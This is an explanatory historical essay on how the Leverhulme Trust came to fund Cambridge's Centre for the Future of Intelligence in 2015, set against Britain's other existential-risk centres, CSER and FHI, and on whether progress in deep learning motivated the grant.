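# The founding of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the growth of Britain's existential-risk centres

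## The three centres and how their funders' reasons can be known

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is a research centre, led from the University of Cambridge, that studies what artificial intelligence may mean for humanity in the near and distant future. The Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation that funds academic research, announced on 3 December 2015 that it would provide up to £10 million over ten years to establish it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), also at Cambridge, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford were older, worked on related questions and were growing at about the same time. In the few years before the award, deep learning, a way of training computer programs on examples, had produced a run of striking results. Whether those results prompted the funding has to be worked out grant by grant, from what funders and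 recipients put on record, because the timing alone does not show it.

### The three centres

CFI has a hub-and-spokes structure, with Cambridge as the hub that holds the grant and partner universities as the spokes. At Cambridge, the philosopher Huw Price became director and Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering who works on machine learning, became his deputy. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, listed the spokes as Oxford under Nick Bostrom, Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan, and the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell. The centre opened in 2016. It studies only AI, but its topics range from autonomous weapons to the philosophical questions that machines more intelligent than people would raise.

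Price had already founded CSER in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Business Insider's *Cambridge University is opening a £10 million centre to study the impact* named Tallinn as CSER's funder. CSER covers many dangers besides AI, which CFI does not. The University of Cambridge (2015) listed climate change, disease, warfare and technological revolutions. Within AI, CSER's concern was narrower than CFI's, because it focused on catastrophe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was CSER's executive director and helped to write the CFI proposal, described the difference between the centres in the same way.

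The philosopher Bostrom founded FHI, the oldest of the three centres, at Oxford in 2005 with money from the technology writer James Martin. It was initially set up for three years but lasted until 2024. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, described a small group that began with the ethics of human enhancement and gradually settled on three interests: technologies that could change the human condition, risks to humanity's future, and methods for thinking about such uncertain matters. AI became a main subject only around 2011. At the time of the Leverhulme award, the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) described FHI as the largest institute in the world working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI.

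The same few people held senior roles across the three centres. Price founded CSER and directed CFI, Ó hÉigeartaigh ran CSER while he developed the bid for CFI, and Bostrom led both FHI and CFI's Oxford spoke. Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh also led a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI strategy, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US-based non-profit founded in 2014. Because of this overlap, if all three centres welcomed a grant in similar words, their statements may not be independent evidence.

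### What the terms mean, and what a funder could have known

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered.

Human-level AI means a machine able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. On timing, Cambridge said in 2015 only that some researchers expected it within the century. Superintelligence means an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every field; Bostrom used the word as the title of his 2014 book. *Pioneering intelligent futures*, the announcement from Price's college, Trinity, argues that a machine that reached the human level might go beyond it, because metabolism and skull size limit a human brain but not a computer.

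Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. A machine-learning program works out its own settings, or parameters, from examples, whereas an older kind of program follows rules written by a person. A neural network passes its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through successive layers of simple units, and each layer turns the previous layer's output into a more abstract description. When the network gets an example wrong, an algorithm called backpropagation traces the error back through the layers and calculates how to adjust the parameters in each.

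Three results show what an attentive funder could have known by 2015. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used such a network to recognise objects in photographs and almost halved the error rate of the best competing methods. In December 2013 researchers at DeepMind, a London company, published *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their program received only the images on the screen of a video game. It stored its experience of play and used random samples of it to improve its network's estimates of which moves would lead to a higher score. The paper's account of the method opens with recent breakthroughs in vision and speech, so readers could already see that the field was advancing. Google bought DeepMind the next month, for £400 million according to Business Insider, and the purchase made the progress visible to people who did not read technical papers.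 In February 2015 a group at Microsoft published *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, announcing in its subtitle that they had surpassed human-level performance on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use as a common test.

"Human-level" in that subtitle refers to performance on one task, sorting photographs into a fixed list of categories. A program can beat people at this and be able to do nothing else, so the phrase has little to do with human-level AI. A funder might have understood this and found the result interesting but not alarming, or might have missed the difference and drawn a much larger conclusion.

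### The dates

The Leverhulme Trust opened its competition for new research centres on 10 December 2014, according to *Picking Winners* (2015), a university research manager's account of handling the call. The Trust made the award almost a year later. The object-recognition result of 2012 and the Atari paper of 2013 were public before the call. The ImageNet paper appeared in February 2015, and *Deep learning*, a review of the field by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, appeared in *Nature* on 27 May 2015, where it reached scientists of every discipline. Both came too late to affect the wording of the call, but anyone writing or judging a bid during 2015 could have read them.

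AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, combined deep neural networks with a search through possible moves. It beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil in October 2015, two months before the Leverhulme award. The match was played in private, and *AlphaGo* (Hassabis 2016) made the result public on 27 January 2016, eight weeks after the award. Unless somebody at the Trust had heard about it privately, AlphaGo played no part in the decision. The news also came too late for the Trust's newsletter reporting the award, which has a printer's stamp dated 25 January 2016.

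### Four kinds of evidence

A funder leaves traces of its reasons at different moments, for different readers, and the traces are not worth the same.

The earliest source is the call for bids, which shows what the funder was looking for before it knew what it would get. In *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015), the Leverhulme Trust asked for research "of the greatest originality" and for bold, "disruptive" thinking on a topic of significance to contemporary societies. The call does not name AI or any other topic, as one would expect from a funder working in responsive mode, where applicants choose the subject and the funder chooses among applicants. Smith (2017), in *Leverhulme boss be bold to capture research centre funding*, reported that the Trust ran its second competition in this mode and put no restriction on subjects. Such a call is good evidence of the qualities a funder valued,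 but almost none of why it ended up funding AI.

The next source is the award notice or, for funders with public databases, the grant page. It is the funder's own statement and the published one closest to the decision, but it tends to be very short. The Leverhulme Trust (2016) covered all four of its new centres in a single paragraph of its January newsletter. The Trust wrote that CFI would develop a new interdisciplinary research field on the long-term impacts of artificial intelligence, but did not mention machine learning or its progress. By contrast, it did explain why the subject of the Sheffield centre mattered, describing climate change as among the greatest challenges facing humanity this century.

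A recipient's statement is what the grant holder or host university said about the purpose of the money. It is usually fuller and more vivid than anything from the funder, so readers can easily mistake it for the funder's view. For example, the Trust committed "up to" £10 million for each centre, while the University of Cambridge announced "an unprecedented £10 million grant". The Trust described a field that the centre would develop, but Cambridge's announcement quoted Stephen Hawking on whether AI would be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and Ghahramani on a field that "continues to advance at a tremendous pace".

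Several organisations also republished the recipients' statements. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) reproduces the text of Cambridge's press release, FLI posted the same text on its own site, and Trinity College reused several of the quotations. The four appearances of Price's remark about machine intelligence as a defining theme of the century are therefore copies of a single statement.

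Some bodies fund one centre and benefit from a grant to another. The Oxford Martin School funded FHI in 2005, and in December 2015 it benefited from Leverhulme's money as a partner in CFI. Its director at the time, Ian Goldin, said then that the School had been an early supporter of research into AI's long-term impacts. He was speaking as a recipient in CFI's case and as a funder in FHI's, but ten years after the School had funded FHI, when AI had become that centre's best-known subject.

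The last kind of evidence is later recollection. It can supply what no notice contains, such as who persuaded whom or what a donor cared about in conversation. Sandberg's report is the richest source of this kind on FHI, and he warns at the start that it is his own perspective and will be neither unbiased nor complete. Hindsight is a deeper problem. Anyone writing about 2005 or 2015 in the 2020s knows how deep learning turned out, and can hardly help giving more room to the episodes that led there. When a memory and a document from the time disagree about a motive, the document should normally take precedence.

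Newspaper explanations belong to none of these kinds unless they quote the funder. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics a New Focus at Cambridge University* (Mizroch, 2015), a *Wall Street Journal* blog post, called the new centre "the latest sign that concerns are rising" about AI. Business Insider reported the same news alongside the growing research efforts of Google, Facebook and Apple. Both connections are journalists' inferences. They may well be right, but they show only that an observer in December 2015 found the link natural.

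### Sorting the reasons

Every reason that a funder itself published, whether in a call, a notice, a grant page or an interview, goes into one of three classes:

- A progress reason: the funder cites recent advances in machine learning as grounds for the grant.
- An importance reason: the funder says that AI matters, or will matter, without citing recent advances.
- A general reason: the funder appeals to something that would apply equally to a grant on another subject, such as originality or the quality of the researchers.

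Every notice of a grant for AI research has to mention AI, so the rule for separating the last two is that naming the topic does not count as giving a reason. What the Trust wrote about Sheffield's centre would count as an importance reason if the subject were AI instead of climate, but what it wrote about CFI only describes the work. The Trust's director, Gordon Marshall, called the subject of each new centre "important and exciting", including forensic science and materials design as well as AI. In the statement that Trinity College printed, he presented the four centres as a major investment in discovery-led research at a time of pressure on funding, and as a vote of confidence in British researchers. By this rule, the Trust's published reasons for CFI are general, though only narrowly.

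Progress in deep learning may still have influenced the award. A reason's absence from the record is informative only to the extent that the funder would have mentioned it if it had mattered. A foundation that invites bids on any subject and announces four winners in one paragraph would probably have written much the same paragraph whether or not its board had discussed deep learning. The application, the referees' reports and the minutes of the meeting could settle the matter, but funders rarely publish them.

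Progress in deep learning could also have influenced the decision indirectly. The results of 2012 to 2015 may have made a machine-learning professor like Ghahramani more willing to put his name to a proposal about the long-term future, and referees more willing to take it seriously. The board might then have sincerely chosen the Cambridge bid for its originality and its people, with deep learning partly responsible for both. In that case, a general reason for the decision would be true but would leave out part of how it came about.

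Ghahramani's remark does not establish the Trust's motive. Cambridge issued the press release quoting him to journalists and the public after the money was secure, and had good reason to make the news sound urgent. Ghahramani was also describing progress in his own field. Price, a philosopher, said in the same release that machine intelligence would be a defining theme of the century, but mentioned no recent result. The release does show that one of CFI's leaders thought progress made the centre timely, so the bid probably contained something similar. Even that would not show why the board chose to fund the centre.

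Progress is also not the only possible cause. In 2009 Bostrom started the book that grew into *Superintelligence*, and in 2011 FHI hired its first technical AI safety researcher, a year before the breakthrough in object recognition. Some people were therefore worried about advanced AI before that breakthrough, and by 2015 famous people were voicing the same worry. A trustee could have come to the subject through Hawking's warnings or Bostrom's book without having heard of neural networks.

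When a funder's stated reasons leave out recent progress in AI, the significance of the omission therefore depends on the funder. It is weak evidence about the motives of a trust in responsive mode, which chooses among the proposals it receives. A donor who sets up a programme only for AI, as Elon Musk did when he paid for most of FLI's grants in 2015, has had to decide that the subject deserves money and has an obvious occasion to explain why now. If such a donor explains the choice at length without mentioning recent progress, the omission is evidence, though not proof, that progress did not motivate the donor.

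## How the Leverhulme Trust chose its first research centres

The Leverhulme Trust funded CFI through a competition open to almost any subject, and CFI's proposal on artificial intelligence was one of four winners. The Trust had no programme on AI at the time and did not start one. How much the subject influenced the award depends on what happened between the call for proposals and the Board's decision, and on who chose at each step.

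### The Trust and its money

William Lever, the first Viscount Leverhulme, made his fortune from soap. When he died in 1925, he left some of his shares in his company, Lever Brothers, in trust, with the income to go to certain trade charities and to scholarships for research and education. Lever Brothers later became part of Unilever. In 1983 the High Court approved a division of the fund, and since then, according to the Leverhulme Trust's *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024*, the Trust has funded only research and education. Its constitution allows it to support any discipline, but the trustees do not fund medicine because other funders already spend heavily on it.

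The Trust grew quickly in the years before the award. Niall FitzGerald, who became chairman in 2013, recalled in the Leverhulme Trust's *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2023* that it gave about £12.6 million in 1996 and just over £50 million in 2013. In 2015 it awarded £110 million. FitzGerald credited this growth with making several new schemes possible, including the research centres. Gordon Marshall, the Trust's director, also said at the time that it had enough money for additional ventures, in an interview in its May newsletter (Leverhulme Trust, 2015). The Trust's growth therefore explains the centres scheme without any reference to AI.

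Marshall had become director in 2011. Fundermental's *Notes from Leverhulme Visit, October 2013* (2013), a blog post by a research manager at the University of Kent, describes him as a sociologist who had run the Economic and Social Research Council, the public funder of social science, and the University of Reading. In the 2015 interview he said that a charitable trust's Board can take on proposals that look riskier because it spends the trust's own money, while research councils spend public money and have to bargain with the government for it. He marvelled that a Board of leading business executives took "such a non-utilitarian and long-term approach to research", and said that it tried to follow Lever's habit of finding talented people and backing their judgement. A proposal about the distant future of AI, which promised no product or early result, could have appealed to such a Board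 even in a quiet year for computer science.

### From the call to the Board's decision

When the Trust opened the competition in December 2014, it allowed each university one bid as lead applicant. It had 14 employees and received more than 4,000 applications a year across its schemes, so it had good reason to let universities make the first selection. *Picking Winners*, from the same Kent blog, describes how one university chose its bid. The research manager gave groups a month and a half to submit three-page outlines, and ten applied. A panel from several faculties had to compare proposals that had little in common and guess which one the Trust would like. The manager wrote to congratulate one group and commiserate with the other nine. The manager resented doing "the funder's work for them", but was glad that the contest had stimulated ten collaborations.

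Kent had chosen its proposal by mid-March 2015, when the article first appeared. Cambridge could also submit only one and, as a much larger university, probably had at least as many ideas to choose from. It chose AI. The Trust therefore never compared the AI proposal with other ideas from Cambridge, and much of the selection took place before any referee or trustee read a proposal. If Cambridge kept to a timetable like Kent's, it also chose before the *Nature* review of deep learning came out in May.

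Less is on record about how the Trust narrowed the field. In later rounds it asked first for outline bids, which implies that those who got through then submitted full bids. The first round could have had the same two stages, since a year passed between the call and the awards. Marshall said that the Trust awarded almost all its money through competitive peer review led by academics, and according to its recent annual reports, the trustees make all decisions in light of the reviewers' comments. The Board was made up of business people, so it presumably relied on reviewers to assess subjects such as atomic-scale chemistry or machine learning.

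The Board announced the awards at the end of 2015, after a final meeting at which it distributed £70 million. Each of the four centres could receive up to £10 million, twice what Marshall had described in May as the upper end of the Trust's large awards. If the Trust counted the centres at their full value, they made up as much as £40 million of the total.

No shortlist or count of the bids has come to light. In January 2015 the Leverhulme Trust reported over 750 applications for 100 Early Career Fellowships and more than 100 bids for 21 artists' residencies, but for the centres it named only the winners. Because each university could submit only one bid, there could be no more bids than British universities, of which there are somewhere above a hundred. Four winners would mean a success rate of about 3 per cent if there were 130 bids, or 10 per cent if there were 40.

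### What the Trust asked for

The Trust wanted originality, "disruptive" thinking, a topic significant to contemporary societies, and research that could bring about a step-change in its field. It expected each centre to draw on a range of disciplines and be capable of winning international recognition. It also reminded applicants of its reputation for research that is fundamental, multi-disciplinary and "perhaps somewhat higher risk".

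An academic at Kent asked what "disruptive" meant, and the research manager telephoned the Trust to find out. The staff there were surprised by the question and said they meant something out of the ordinary that would change how people think and work. The word therefore described the research the Trust wanted and did not refer to "disruptive technologies", a phrase people often apply to AI.

Progress in AI could also have helped the Cambridge bid because the Trust suggested that centres might bring new mixes of disciplines to bear on "an emerging topic of societal significance". A judge applying that phrase to AI in 2015 might have thought of image recognition, but equally of Hawking's warnings. The Board cannot have applied the phrase strictly, since it also chose forensic science, an established field. By the next round the Trust had replaced the phrase with "particular topic".

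The demand for novelty, however, was an obstacle for a bid about AI. According to *Picking Winners*, the call required a centre to be "realistic" but so new that no equivalent existed anywhere in the world. FHI was already studying the long-term future of AI, but its director was to lead CFI's Oxford spoke, so the bid included its most obvious rival.

In May 2015 Marshall added that he hoped for bold research that another agency would be unlikely to fund. Progress in deep learning could even have counted against a bid. Technology companies were already spending heavily on machine learning, so a centre proposing more of it would have struggled to claim that nobody else would fund it. The long-term impacts of AI were a safer subject because they had no established place in public research funding.

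### What £10 million could pay for

The fullest surviving rules for the scheme come from its second round, which closed in January 2018, and some details may have differed in the first. According to the University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round*, a centre could receive up to £1 million a year for five to ten years. At least 75 per cent had to go on research staff, a category that covered research assistants, postgraduate students and the cost of replacing academics' teaching. The rest could pay for technical and computing staff, travel and consumables.

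A centre receiving the full £1 million a year would have to spend at least £750,000 of it on research staff and at most £250,000 on everything else, or £7.5 million and £2.5 million over ten years. If a researcher costs £50,000 a year in salary, national insurance and pension (an assumed round figure), £750,000 pays for 15 people. A hub with three spokes would have to share those 15 among four universities.

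A fixed ceiling also loses value as prices rise. In its general advice on budgets in 2015, the Trust said it would try to cover inflation in salaries, subject to any maximum grant. A centre already at its maximum would therefore get no extra money for inflation. With inflation at 2 per cent a year, the £1 million it received in its tenth year would be worth about £837,000 in first-year prices.

The Trust did not pay overheads or fund infrastructure. British universities usually calculate the "full economic cost" of research, which adds a share of buildings and administration to the direct expenses, but the Trust does not make awards on that basis. The host university had to supply offices, work space and other support. The University of Glasgow's guidance for the next competition, *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027*, warns staff that past centres have needed significant in-kind contributions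 from the departments involved. A centre therefore costs more than its £10 million grant, and the university covers the difference. This gives the university a reason to nominate a subject it wants for itself, whatever it thinks the Trust would like.

These terms suit work whose main expense is people, such as a centre that brings philosophers and computer scientists together. If they applied in the first round, they did not exclude laboratory science, since Liverpool won with a materials centre. It had a new research building, the Materials Innovation Factory, to house the centre.

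The 2018 rules contained a milder version of the novelty test, under which a centre must not duplicate work already under way at a comparable scale in another university or research-council centre. The Trust also planned a review partway through each grant and said it would not normally provide follow-on funding.

### The four winners

In January 2016 the Leverhulme Trust gave each winner one sentence.

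| Centre | Lead university and director | What the Trust said the centre would do | Reason for caring about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Intelligence | Cambridge, Huw Price | Develop a new interdisciplinary field on the long-term impacts of AI | None |
| Forensic Science | Dundee, Sue Black | Disrupt inertia in forensic science and open a way to innovation, enterprise and engagement | Implied: the field is stuck |
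| Functional Materials Design | Liverpool, Andrew Cooper | Drive a "design revolution" for materials at the atomic scale by joining chemistry with computer science | None |
| Climate Change Mitigation | Sheffield, David Beerling | Address global climate change | One of the century's greatest challenges |

Much of this language echoes the call, in which the Trust had asked for approaches that might "establish or reshape a field of study". The Trust described Cambridge as developing a field, Dundee as disrupting one and Liverpool as revolutionising the way its chemists work. Its description of CFI is therefore best read as a statement that the proposal met the terms of the competition.

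The Trust mentioned advanced technology only in the sentence about materials, where it wrote that chemists would use "state-of-the-art computer science". The sentence about the AI centre has no similar reference to the state of computing, which suggests that recent progress was not foremost in the writer's mind. This is only weak evidence, because there are just four sentences to compare and the phrase about materials describes a method, not a reason for acting in 2015.

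Liverpool's publicity was much more detailed than the Trust's sentence. In Innovate UK Business Connect's *£10M Awarded for Leverhulme Centre in New Materials* (2015), Cooper said that the award recognised Liverpool's strength in materials chemistry and computer science, and the article listed carbon emissions and clean energy among the problems that better materials could help solve. The Trust had mentioned neither. Cambridge's announcement also went beyond the Trust's wording, with quotations about the pace and dangers of AI. The Trust was restrained and the host university enthusiastic about both centres, so the contrast over CFI is not evidence that the Trust held strong views about AI and kept them quiet.

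### What kind of reasons these were

Nearly all the reasons given in the call and in Marshall's interview are general, like those in the award notice, and none concerns progress in AI. A step-change, a mix of disciplines, higher risk and a low chance of other funding would all be reasons to support a centre for forensic science as well as one for AI.

The criterion of significance to contemporary societies is harder to classify. It is general in that every bid had to meet it, but a bid about AI could meet it only if the Board judged that AI matters. The Board must therefore have accepted something like the importance of AI as a reason for choosing CFI, although it never published such a reason. We cannot tell from the criterion whether recent advances also helped persuade the Board.

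The criteria that the Trust now applies to all its grants include "importance", by which it means that the work will enable further research, and "significance", by which it means that the work is relevant outside a single field and can excite people in other disciplines. Neither term refers to the subject's effect on the world. A referee using these definitions could give a high mark to a study of AI's future because it would interest both philosophers and engineers, without having an opinion about how soon powerful machines might arrive.

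### Whether news about AI moved the judges

News about AI, or whatever Cambridge's unpublished bid said about recent progress, may still have influenced the referees and trustees. The published criteria do not rule this out, because they included originality and significance, which people judge by what they already know.

The Trust's next call, in 2017, offers some evidence of whether its Board had come to want research on AI. AlphaGo's victories had by then made progress in AI famous, and the Board could have asked for such research. Instead, the Trust expressed a preference about disciplines. It hoped that the new round would bring in the social sciences and humanities "more authentically". It explained that many applicants in the first round had mixed disciplines but had framed their proposals mainly in the terms of the physical and life sciences.

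Universities acted on the hint. The University of Kent's *Leverhulme Research Centres* (2017), a notice to its own academics, said that the Trust was particularly keen on those subjects and that the university's internal panel would take this into account. The Trust could thus influence what universities submitted while leaving the choice of topic open, but it did not use that influence to ask for more work on AI.

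The same comment suggests another explanation for CFI's success. Most of the competing bids seem to have come from natural scientists. CFI's came from a philosopher who proposed to work with a professor of machine learning on a matter of public concern, a mixture the Trust later wished it had seen more often. The other three winners all work in natural or applied science, so CFI also gave the Board some balance. This explanation is conjecture, since the Trust expressed its preference in 2017 and may not have held it in 2015. But it is based on what the Trust said about the bids it received, while the case for the influence of AI news rests on little more than the dates.

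### The later rounds

In January 2015 Marshall hoped the competition would prove popular enough to run regularly, and the Trust went on to hold further rounds with outline deadlines in January 2018, April 2021 and June 2024. The Trust dropped the word "disruptive" from the second-round call but kept the step-change, the mixed disciplines and the appetite for risk. When the fourth round opened, Research Professional News reported that it would be very similar to earlier rounds, again with no restriction on themes. Under a new rule, universities that already hosted two centres could not lead a bid. The University of Oxford told its staff that it was among those excluded, though it could still join a bid as a partner.

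By 2024, when FitzGerald retired, the Trust had funded ten centres: the original four and six more from the second and third rounds. In March 2025 it chose another three, to study slavery in war, the interactions between human life and artificial intelligence, and how humanity can adapt and thrive in space. At least two of the thirteen centres are therefore about AI, and the Trust chose them nearly ten years apart. If the Trust had a settled interest in AI, it would probably have supported the subject more often, or at least said that it wanted to.

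The next competition follows the same pattern with more money. In *Research funding requires research capacity*, the Trust's director, Vignoles, announced that it would mark its centenary by spending an extra £100 million over several years, on top of its usual £120 million a year. Times Higher Education's *£100 million investment 'shows confidence' in blue-sky research* reported that £50 million of this would go to new research centres, enough for five at the full £10 million. The call will open in February 2027, again without disciplinary restrictions, and universities began their internal contests in 2026. The University of Bath's *Selection process for Leverhulme Centenary Centres* (2026) repeats the Trust's wish for approaches that may establish or reshape a field, in almost the same words as in December 2014. Bath also requires each of its teams to involve at least three of its four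 faculties and school.

Alan Jope, a former chief executive of Unilever who succeeded FitzGerald as chairman, came closer to justifying AI research by its importance than anyone at the Trust had in 2015. His foreword to the 2024 annual report listed technological transformation among the urgent challenges facing the world. As an example of the need for interdisciplinary research, he wrote that debates about how society can live with AI need politics, sociology, economics and law as well as computer science. He mentioned no recent advances in machine learning, although they had been widely reported by 2025. The Trust's silence about deep learning in 2015 is therefore weak evidence that the trustees were unaware of it.

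## The Cambridge proposal and its case for a centre on AI

The Leverhulme Trust left the choice of subject to its applicants, so the Cambridge applicants had to make the case for a centre on AI. Their bid remains unpublished, and their reasoning is known only from announcements in the first days of December 2015, a few press interviews and what some of them wrote years later.

### Who made the bid

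Price led the group that won the money, according to *A Fair Go*, a University of Cambridge profile marking his retirement from his chair in 2020. His interest in AI went back to 2011. In *Philosophy at Cambridge* (2020), a faculty newsletter, he recalled sharing a taxi that summer with Jaan Tallinn, who told him that machine intelligence might far exceed human intelligence, perhaps quickly once machines could improve themselves. Price had come across the idea before, but had never met anyone who took it so seriously, let alone someone from the computer industry. He took up the subject a year before deep learning's breakthrough in object recognition.

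The Trust opened its competition on 10 December 2014, but Price remembered the announcement as coming a week after a conference on AI that CSER and FLI had organised in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Perhaps he first heard of the competition from the Trust's January newsletter. Since the call came before the conference, the conference can have influenced only the bid. Price also recalled that the Trust wanted big ideas that could make a difference to the future of humanity. "It seemed perfect for us," he wrote. The Trust had asked only for a topic significant to contemporary societies, so he seems to have remembered the call as closer to his own interests than it was.

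Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the proposal at CSER, with help from Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH). Price said that a bid combining four universities and so many disciplines would have been impossible without CRASSH's "vision and expertise", though nobody explained what its staff did. Trinity College credited both centres with "pivotal roles", and CSER also named both. When Ó hÉigeartaigh announced the grant to people who worked on AI safety, he mentioned only CSER, presumably because those readers knew it. The Trust may have cared more about CRASSH, since a humanities centre set the bid apart from the many first-round proposals framed in natural-science terms.

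Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the username Sean_o_h, that CSER and CFI were both quite different from what he would have designed himself. He had been too junior to set CSER's direction, and a board of professors, mostly from outside the field, was already in place. In 2015, the year of the bid, he talked to Bostrom about resigning, and Bostrom persuaded him to stay. At CFI he developed one of several programmes. He wrote this in a heated exchange about FHI after it had closed, and he had reason to stress how little freedom he had compared with Bostrom. Still, his account fits the other evidence that the bid was joint work by people with different interests.

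As deputy director, Ghahramani gave the proposal a senior figure from machine learning. The Trust's director, Marshall, told Mizroch that the team also included political scientists, lawyers, psychologists and technologists. This is one of his few known remarks about CFI in particular, and it concerns the mix of people, one of the competition's general criteria. He added that Unilever had no official role in allocating the Trust's money, although several former Unilever employees sat on the Board.

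### What the partner universities were to do

The three spokes gave the bid a well-known name at each partner university, but the partners stood to gain different things. At Oxford, Bostrom's institute, FHI, was already working on the long-term future of AI, and he said the money would let it expand its research, so to that extent the Oxford spoke was a grant to an existing programme.

Shanahan described more specific plans for his work at Imperial in *Artificial intelligence*, an interview with Mendoza for Imperial's website in January 2016. He had spent ten years mainly on understanding how brains work, writing computer code that imitates some of their networks. The new centre would let him divide his time more evenly between building AI and thinking about its effects, and he expected to translate between the technical researchers and the philosophers and social scientists.

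One of Imperial's subjects was the transparency of machine decisions. If a program recommends one medical treatment over another, or advises the police whom to arrest, people need to know how it reached its answer. Shanahan said engineers could design the underlying method so that its decisions are easier to examine, or add tools to an existing program that display, for instance, the choices it faced. He illustrated the need for transparency with a program that could tell jaguars from leopards and cheetahs but identified a sofa with a jaguar-print cover as a jaguar.

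Another Imperial project was about what the philosopher Aaron Sloman called "the space of possible minds". Human minds are one kind among many on Earth, and AI might add more. Shanahan planned to work on this with Nicky Clayton and Lucy Cheke, Cambridge researchers who study intelligent animals such as crows. He also planned to ask what rights a machine with human-level cognition might have.

These two projects depended on recent progress to very different degrees. A philosopher could have compared human, animal and machine minds in 1980, but transparency became a pressing problem because programs that learn from examples were becoming useful, and these contain no list of rules that a person can read. Shanahan did not name deep learning, but the error he described, mistaking one thing for another because it has the right texture, is one that learned image classifiers make.

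The announcements did not describe Berkeley's share of the work, and Russell appears in them mainly as an authority on AI's importance. Price did tell Mizroch that a major focus of the four universities would be "the value alignment program", in which programmers would work with ethicists and philosophers on code to govern how AI systems behave. Shanahan explained the underlying worry, which is that a very capable machine could do harm without being human-like or malicious. Because it is intelligent, it can find many ways to carry out an instruction, some with side effects that nobody foresaw. He cited Bostrom's thought experiment of a machine told to make paperclips, which becomes so good at the task that it eventually turns all the Earth's resources into them. The argument applies to any machine that pursues a goal well, whatever technique produced it.

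The grant gave each university too little money to run its spoke as a separate department. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected it to create about ten postdoctoral posts, or two or three for each of the four universities if they shared them equally. Price later listed ten projects in an account for the European Philosophy of Science Association. Each had an academic leader, and most involved more than one institution and had at least one postdoctoral researcher. Some were technical, such as one on aligning AI with human values, while others, including one on AI and democracy, were in the humanities and social sciences.

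### Why the bid was for a separate centre

Cambridge already had CSER, which studied the dangers of AI, and could have asked for money to enlarge it. In the December 2015 announcement, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that CFI would build on CSER's work on high-level AI while placing those concerns "in a broader context". His examples were different kinds of intelligence, the responsible development of technology, and autonomous weapons and drones.

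Neither he nor Price said why this required a new institution, but the reason may have been the Trust's demand for a centre with no equivalent anywhere. An expanded CSER would not have met that demand, and a new centre devoted only to catastrophic risk from AI would have closely resembled CSER and FHI. A centre on everything that AI might mean for humanity had a better claim to be new. Lawyers, psychologists and political scientists could also contribute to a centre this broad. Price claimed in 2020 that CFI was probably the first research centre in the interdisciplinary field of "AI Impacts", which is true only if the field includes much more than the risks that FHI had already studied for years.

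The applicants had to present the field as new and themselves as experienced in it. Price said in December 2015 that people had "barely begun" to consider the effects of machine intelligence. Bostrom called the field "fledgling" and, in the same statement, called FHI a world-leading pioneer of it. Both descriptions could be true because only a handful of people worked in the field. The statements show how well the subject suited a funder that wanted originality and a good chance of success.

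The wider remit suited the funding competition, but it would be unfair to call it only a tactic, because it also fit Price's own views. He argued in the 2020 newsletter that even if people manage the risks safely, AI will still bring many short-term and long-term challenges, and that there is no reason to expect the best outcomes to happen by themselves. Someone who believed this would want a broader centre whoever was paying. The surviving documents do not show how much each motive shaped the remit.

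### The claims of December 2015

Cambridge made its public case in a press release, *The future of intelligence*, which presents the centre as a response to the Trust's call for bold and disruptive thinking. By the university's account, a funding competition prompted the proposal, and the release cites no result in machine learning as a cause. Its case for studying AI combines claims from several speakers, and only some of those claims depended on anything that had happened since 2012.

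Cambridge began its proposal by arguing that because human-level intelligence already exists in human brains, something similar may be possible in computers. Without biological constraints, such machines might become much more intelligent than people. Price and Tallinn had discussed much the same possibility in a taxi in 2011, and the argument does not depend on the progress in image recognition since then.

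The case for opening a research centre in 2015 also depended on when human-level AI might arrive. If it were five hundred years away, its mere possibility would be a poor reason to open one. Cambridge conceded that the timing was hard to predict and attributed the estimate of "within this century" to some unnamed researchers. Recent progress may well have influenced their forecasts, but the university did not say so. It wrote that technology and science were "now converging" on human-level AI, but cited no survey or experiment.

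Russell suggested that the arrival of machines more intelligent than people would be "the biggest event in human history", and Hawking that it was likely to be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Both remarks concern what would follow if such machines existed, so they can be true however slowly the technology is moving. Hawking concluded that there was huge value in getting it right. This assumes that people can improve the outcome by thinking about it beforehand, and a sceptic could reply that nobody in 2015 knew what kind of machine to prepare for. Shanahan partly agreed. He told Mendoza that the most sophisticated robot had no more of a mind than a toaster, and that nobody knew whether or how human-level intelligence would come. He still argued for caution, because he thought it reckless not to consider it as a possible outcome of current research.

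Price predicted that machine intelligence would be one of the defining themes of the century, without a recent result to support the prediction. He also complained that people had hardly begun to consider the consequences. This argument from neglect would have been even stronger ten years earlier, when fewer people were working on the subject.

Only Ghahramani argued from recent advances. He said that machine learning continued to advance "at a tremendous pace" and that machines had near-human abilities at many cognitive tasks, such as recognising images, translating between languages and driving cars. He concluded that people needed to understand where this was leading. *Zoubin Ghahramani appointed Deputy Director of the new Leverhulme Centre* (2016), a notice on the website of the University of Cambridge's machine-learning group, reprinted his remarks in January without those of Price,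 Russell or Hawking.

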